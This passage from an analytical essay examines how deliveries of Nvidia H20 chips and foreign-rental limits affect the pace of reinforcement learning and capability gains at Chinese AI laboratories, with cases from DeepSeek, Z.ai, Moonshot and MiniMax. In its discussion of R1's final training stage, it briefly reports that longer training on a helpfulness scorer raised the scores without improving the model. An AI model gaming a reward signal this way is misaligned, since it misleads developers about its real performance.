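| Long agent tasks | 64.0% | 68.2% | 4.2 points |

In the second row, the laboratory has already used ten times the RL compute it took to achieve half the available gain. Hardly any gain is left, so even the fastest possible RL adds half a point. The laboratory could still benefit from switching to longer answers or larger batches, which raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, but the improvement would take longer to appear.

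The weak base model starts at 20%, and RL can raise it only to 40%. Two months of RL achieves the same share of the possible gain, but the possible gain is half as large. This laboratory would probably do better to free its H800s for pretraining.

If the chips arrive in ten monthly batches of 10,000, RL runs at almost twice its old speed in the first month and 2.9 times in the second. It reaches its maximum speed in the fourth month, when the laboratory has 40,000 new H20s. The last six batches only add more copies of the model. Splitting up a delivery therefore delays growth in the number of copies much more than growth in capability. A government that approved sales in small batches might see most of the effect on RL before it had approved half of the chips.

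The last row assumes tasks like the grid game in Gao and colleagues' tests, where each H20 generated rollouts at about 18% of an H800's speed. At that rate, even 100,000 H20s can't generate all the rollouts, so some H800s have to keep generating them, and RL runs 2.8 times as fast as before.

These cases can combine. A laboratory that has a weak base model, trains on long tasks and receives its chips in monthly instalments might see a gain too small to distinguish from normal variation between test runs.

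### Sooner, or in smaller steps?

One can reasonably argue that RL makes a delivery's effect on capability more sudden, because the first gain comes within months, or less sudden, because the gain comes as a series of modest improvements instead of one large one.

Suppose two laboratories each gain 20 points in the year after a delivery. One uses its chips for heavier inference and RL, and gains 3 points after one month, another 7 after three months, another 4 after seven and another 6 after twelve. The other uses them for pretraining, and gains nothing until the ninth month, when it releases a model that is 20 points better.

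Over the first three months, the RL laboratory gains 10 points and the pretraining laboratory gains none. But the RL laboratory never gains more than 10 points in any three-month period, while the pretraining laboratory gains all 20 at once. The arguments are therefore compatible. An official deciding on an export licence probably cares more about the first three months, because they determine how much time there is to react. Someone who has to prepare for what each new model can do, such as a bank's security team, probably cares more about the largest single gain.

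The case for smaller steps assumes that the chips could otherwise have gone to pretraining. This is true of H200s, but H20s are so slow at training that a laboratory gives up little pretraining by using them for rollouts. It mainly gives up the pretraining that its H800s could have done while they serve as RL trainers, and it can limit that loss by running RL more slowly. A delivery of H20s can therefore bring an early gain without making the later step much smaller, so its overall effect on capability is more sudden.

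Outsiders also see only the models a laboratory releases. The laboratory can release each improved version, or keep training for a year and release once. With a single release, a series of small gains would look like one large jump, even though the laboratory's researchers would have had improved versions for months.

### DeepSeek's fast R1 and slow V4

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). This is the best-known example of a large gain soon after a base model's release. R1-Zero, the experimental version DeepSeek trained first, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through RL alone.

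DeepSeek's computation was quick. R1-Zero's run took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. Because R1-Zero wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek then trained R1 in several further stages, which took another 80 hours on the same number of chips. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of what V3's pretraining took.

But the four weeks between the releases are a poor measure of how long R1 took to develop. DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of a model from the R1 series, so it must have had an early version of R1 before it finished V3. It had also tried the method on a smaller model, with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips. The 278 hours are a better guide to how fast RL can be once everything is ready, but they exclude all the preparation.

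R1 also didn't depend on a new chip delivery. Its 512 chips were a quarter of the number DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3. R1 required a strong base model and a working method, and more chips would at best have shortened a run of less than two weeks.

New chips could cause a sudden gain by letting a laboratory allow longer answers. After 8,200 updates in this run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from about 33,000 tokens to 66,000. The model's answers immediately became longer and its scores jumped. Longer answers take more compute to generate, so a laboratory that had kept its limit low to save compute might see a similar jump if it raised the limit after a delivery.

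More chips would not have helped other parts of R1's training. In the final stage, DeepSeek used a second model to score how helpful the answers were, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates. It had found that training longer on these scores raised them without making the model better, and that performance on programming problems fell.

DeepSeek's V4 came out 16 months after V3. ChinaTalk translated an account by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose sources describe a serious training failure in mid-2025 and internal disagreement about the direction of training. They also attribute the gap to the work of moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. ChinaTalk adds that DeepSeek lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and other companies.

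According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's attempt to use Chinese chips probably led to the failed run and delayed V4 by months, and DeepSeek probably trained the final model on Nvidia chips after all. If this account is right, a laboratory that switches to an unfamiliar chip can fall below its trend for a while, which is very different from adding H20s to a system that already uses them.

Money may also have mattered. In 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". By April 2026, 36Kr's sources were describing a shortage of both computing power and cash, and DeepSeek was looking for outside investors. It is hard to say how much sooner V4 would have appeared with more chips but the same budget and staff.

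During the long wait, DeepSeek released better versions of R1 after more RL, which fits the idea of smaller, earlier steps. But DeepSeek said in its own technical report that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, and ChinaTalk thought the gap was larger. The smaller steps evidently didn't remove the need for a new base model.

### The 2025 halt in H20 sales

If new chips affected model capability quickly, Chinese AI progress might have slowed from April to July 2025, when the United States blocked H20 exports, and sped up afterwards.

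The halt was probably too short, and China's stock of chips too large, for any effect on model capability to be visible. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of more powerful ones. At the 2024 rate, a three-month halt would have kept about 250,000 chips out of China, while the million from 2024 kept running.

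The loss was larger if the 1.3 million H20s on order would otherwise have arrived in those months. Even then, laboratories lost only chips they were expecting, so their existing work could continue. A shortage would have appeared later, as projects that started late or never started, and there is no public list of such projects.

Companies could also protect their training. Blablová and Rahman mention that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run inference on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A company that did this during the halt might have given its users worse service without delaying its next model.

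The return of H20 sales is no better as a test. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips soon after Washington allowed their sale, so there was no large, well-documented inflow in the summer of 2025 whose effects could be measured.

### Losing access to chips

The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad would reduce a laboratory's supply of chips, and their effect on model capability should be less sudden than that of a delivery. A laboratory that loses chips keeps the weights it has trained, so its model still improves, but more slowly. In the earlier example, halving RL throughput would leave the score at about 62% after two months instead of 64%. But the number of copies the laboratory can run would fall as soon as it lost the chips.

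Early reports do describe delays. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reports by Reuters and The Information, all based on insiders' accounts. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but moved its target to the end of the year, and the restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and its next model, Kimi K4, would then appear in mid-2027.

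The new rule is unlikely to explain Z.ai's first delay. KIberblick published its summary on 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February to get a licence. Some of them may have cut off customers early, or Z.ai may have reserved its remaining chips for other work. But software releases often slip by a month for ordinary reasons.

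Moonshot's estimate is more informative because it describes what the company stands to lose. The Information reported that Nvidia chips in other countries were crucial to developing Kimi K3. If each new model takes a fixed amount of computation, doubling the time between models implies that about half of Moonshot's computing power for development is abroad. But the estimate is only a forecast of what would happen, and it comes from people with a reason to emphasise the damage.

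MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 out of 100, named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, and promised a stronger version soon. M4 came out two weeks after the new rule, so most of the shortage must predate the rule.

Chi and Xu write for the state-run Global Times, and their article is about how Chinese companies overcome shortages. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026), a longer account of the same event, also reports the score of 50 but doesn't link it to chips. In that account, Yan lists too little computing power, an immature model design, incomplete systems and a lack of good data as difficulties.

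According to the same account, MiniMax made many other changes before M4. Its previous model, M3, had disappointed, and had been the work of only one department. The whole company then spent five months on language models. Over the past year, it also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure, including its clusters, storage and the sandboxes for agent tasks. Any of these changes could have improved M4 as much as extra chips would have.

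M4 is better evidence that weak chips can support a lot of RL. MiniMax reports that RL took 20% as much compute as pretraining, compared with less than 4% for R1-Zero. It also reports that RL and evaluation together take 30 to 40% of its research and development compute. MiniMax redesigned the model's attention so that it needs a quarter as much cache, and moved most of the cache from the chips' memory to solid-state drives.

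With these changes, Huawei's 950DT generated text for M4 at three times the rate that Nvidia's GB300 did for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, with the same speed for each user. The 950DT has only 13% of the GB300's processing power and half its memory capacity. Because the models differ, much of the advantage comes from M4's design. MiniMax says this let it do RL on a very large scale at low cost. A company in that position could probably start using a delivery of slow chips quickly, and Yan's promise of a stronger version soon suggests that MiniMax expects to improve M4 without a new base model.

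### What else changed at the same time?

Better algorithms can have as large an effect as a big delivery. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a few months earlier. V3 performed at least as well, but training it took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, compared with 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it leaves out earlier experiments. But an 11-fold reduction in GPU-hours is more than twice the 4.7-fold increase in RL throughput that 39,000 H20s could provide.

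Shortages also encourage this kind of work. Yan said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, partly because its attention now uses only about 0.2% of the data. Chi and Xu don't explain how MiniMax measured this, and the gain is unlikely to apply to every workload. Still, a lab that loses chips and responds by improving its software might show no slowdown. If it later received new chips, it would get more out of each one than before, and the model could improve faster than the size of the delivery would suggest.

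Laboratories also train on the outputs of their rivals' models, which is called distillation. A Chinese model that improved soon after a chip delivery might have improved because an American company had just released a better model to distill. KIberblick names both the chip rules and protection against distillation as causes of the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. Both obstacles affected the same laboratories in the same month, so the release dates can't show how much each contributed.

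Rented chips make it hard to know how much computing power a laboratory had before a delivery. Import figures would have missed the foreign chips behind Kimi K3. A laboratory that received 100,000 H20s at home might also rent fewer chips abroad, and so gain much less than 100,000 chips' worth of compute.

China's own supply of AI chips has been growing quickly. Chi and Xu report that companies shipped about 2 million data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, with a rising share from Chinese makers. At the end of September, the country's AI computing capacity was 2,592 quintillion operations per second, up 146% in a year. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, 100,000 H20s would add about 0.6%. Their effect would be very hard to see in national trends, even if one laboratory's model made several months' worth of progress in a few weeks.
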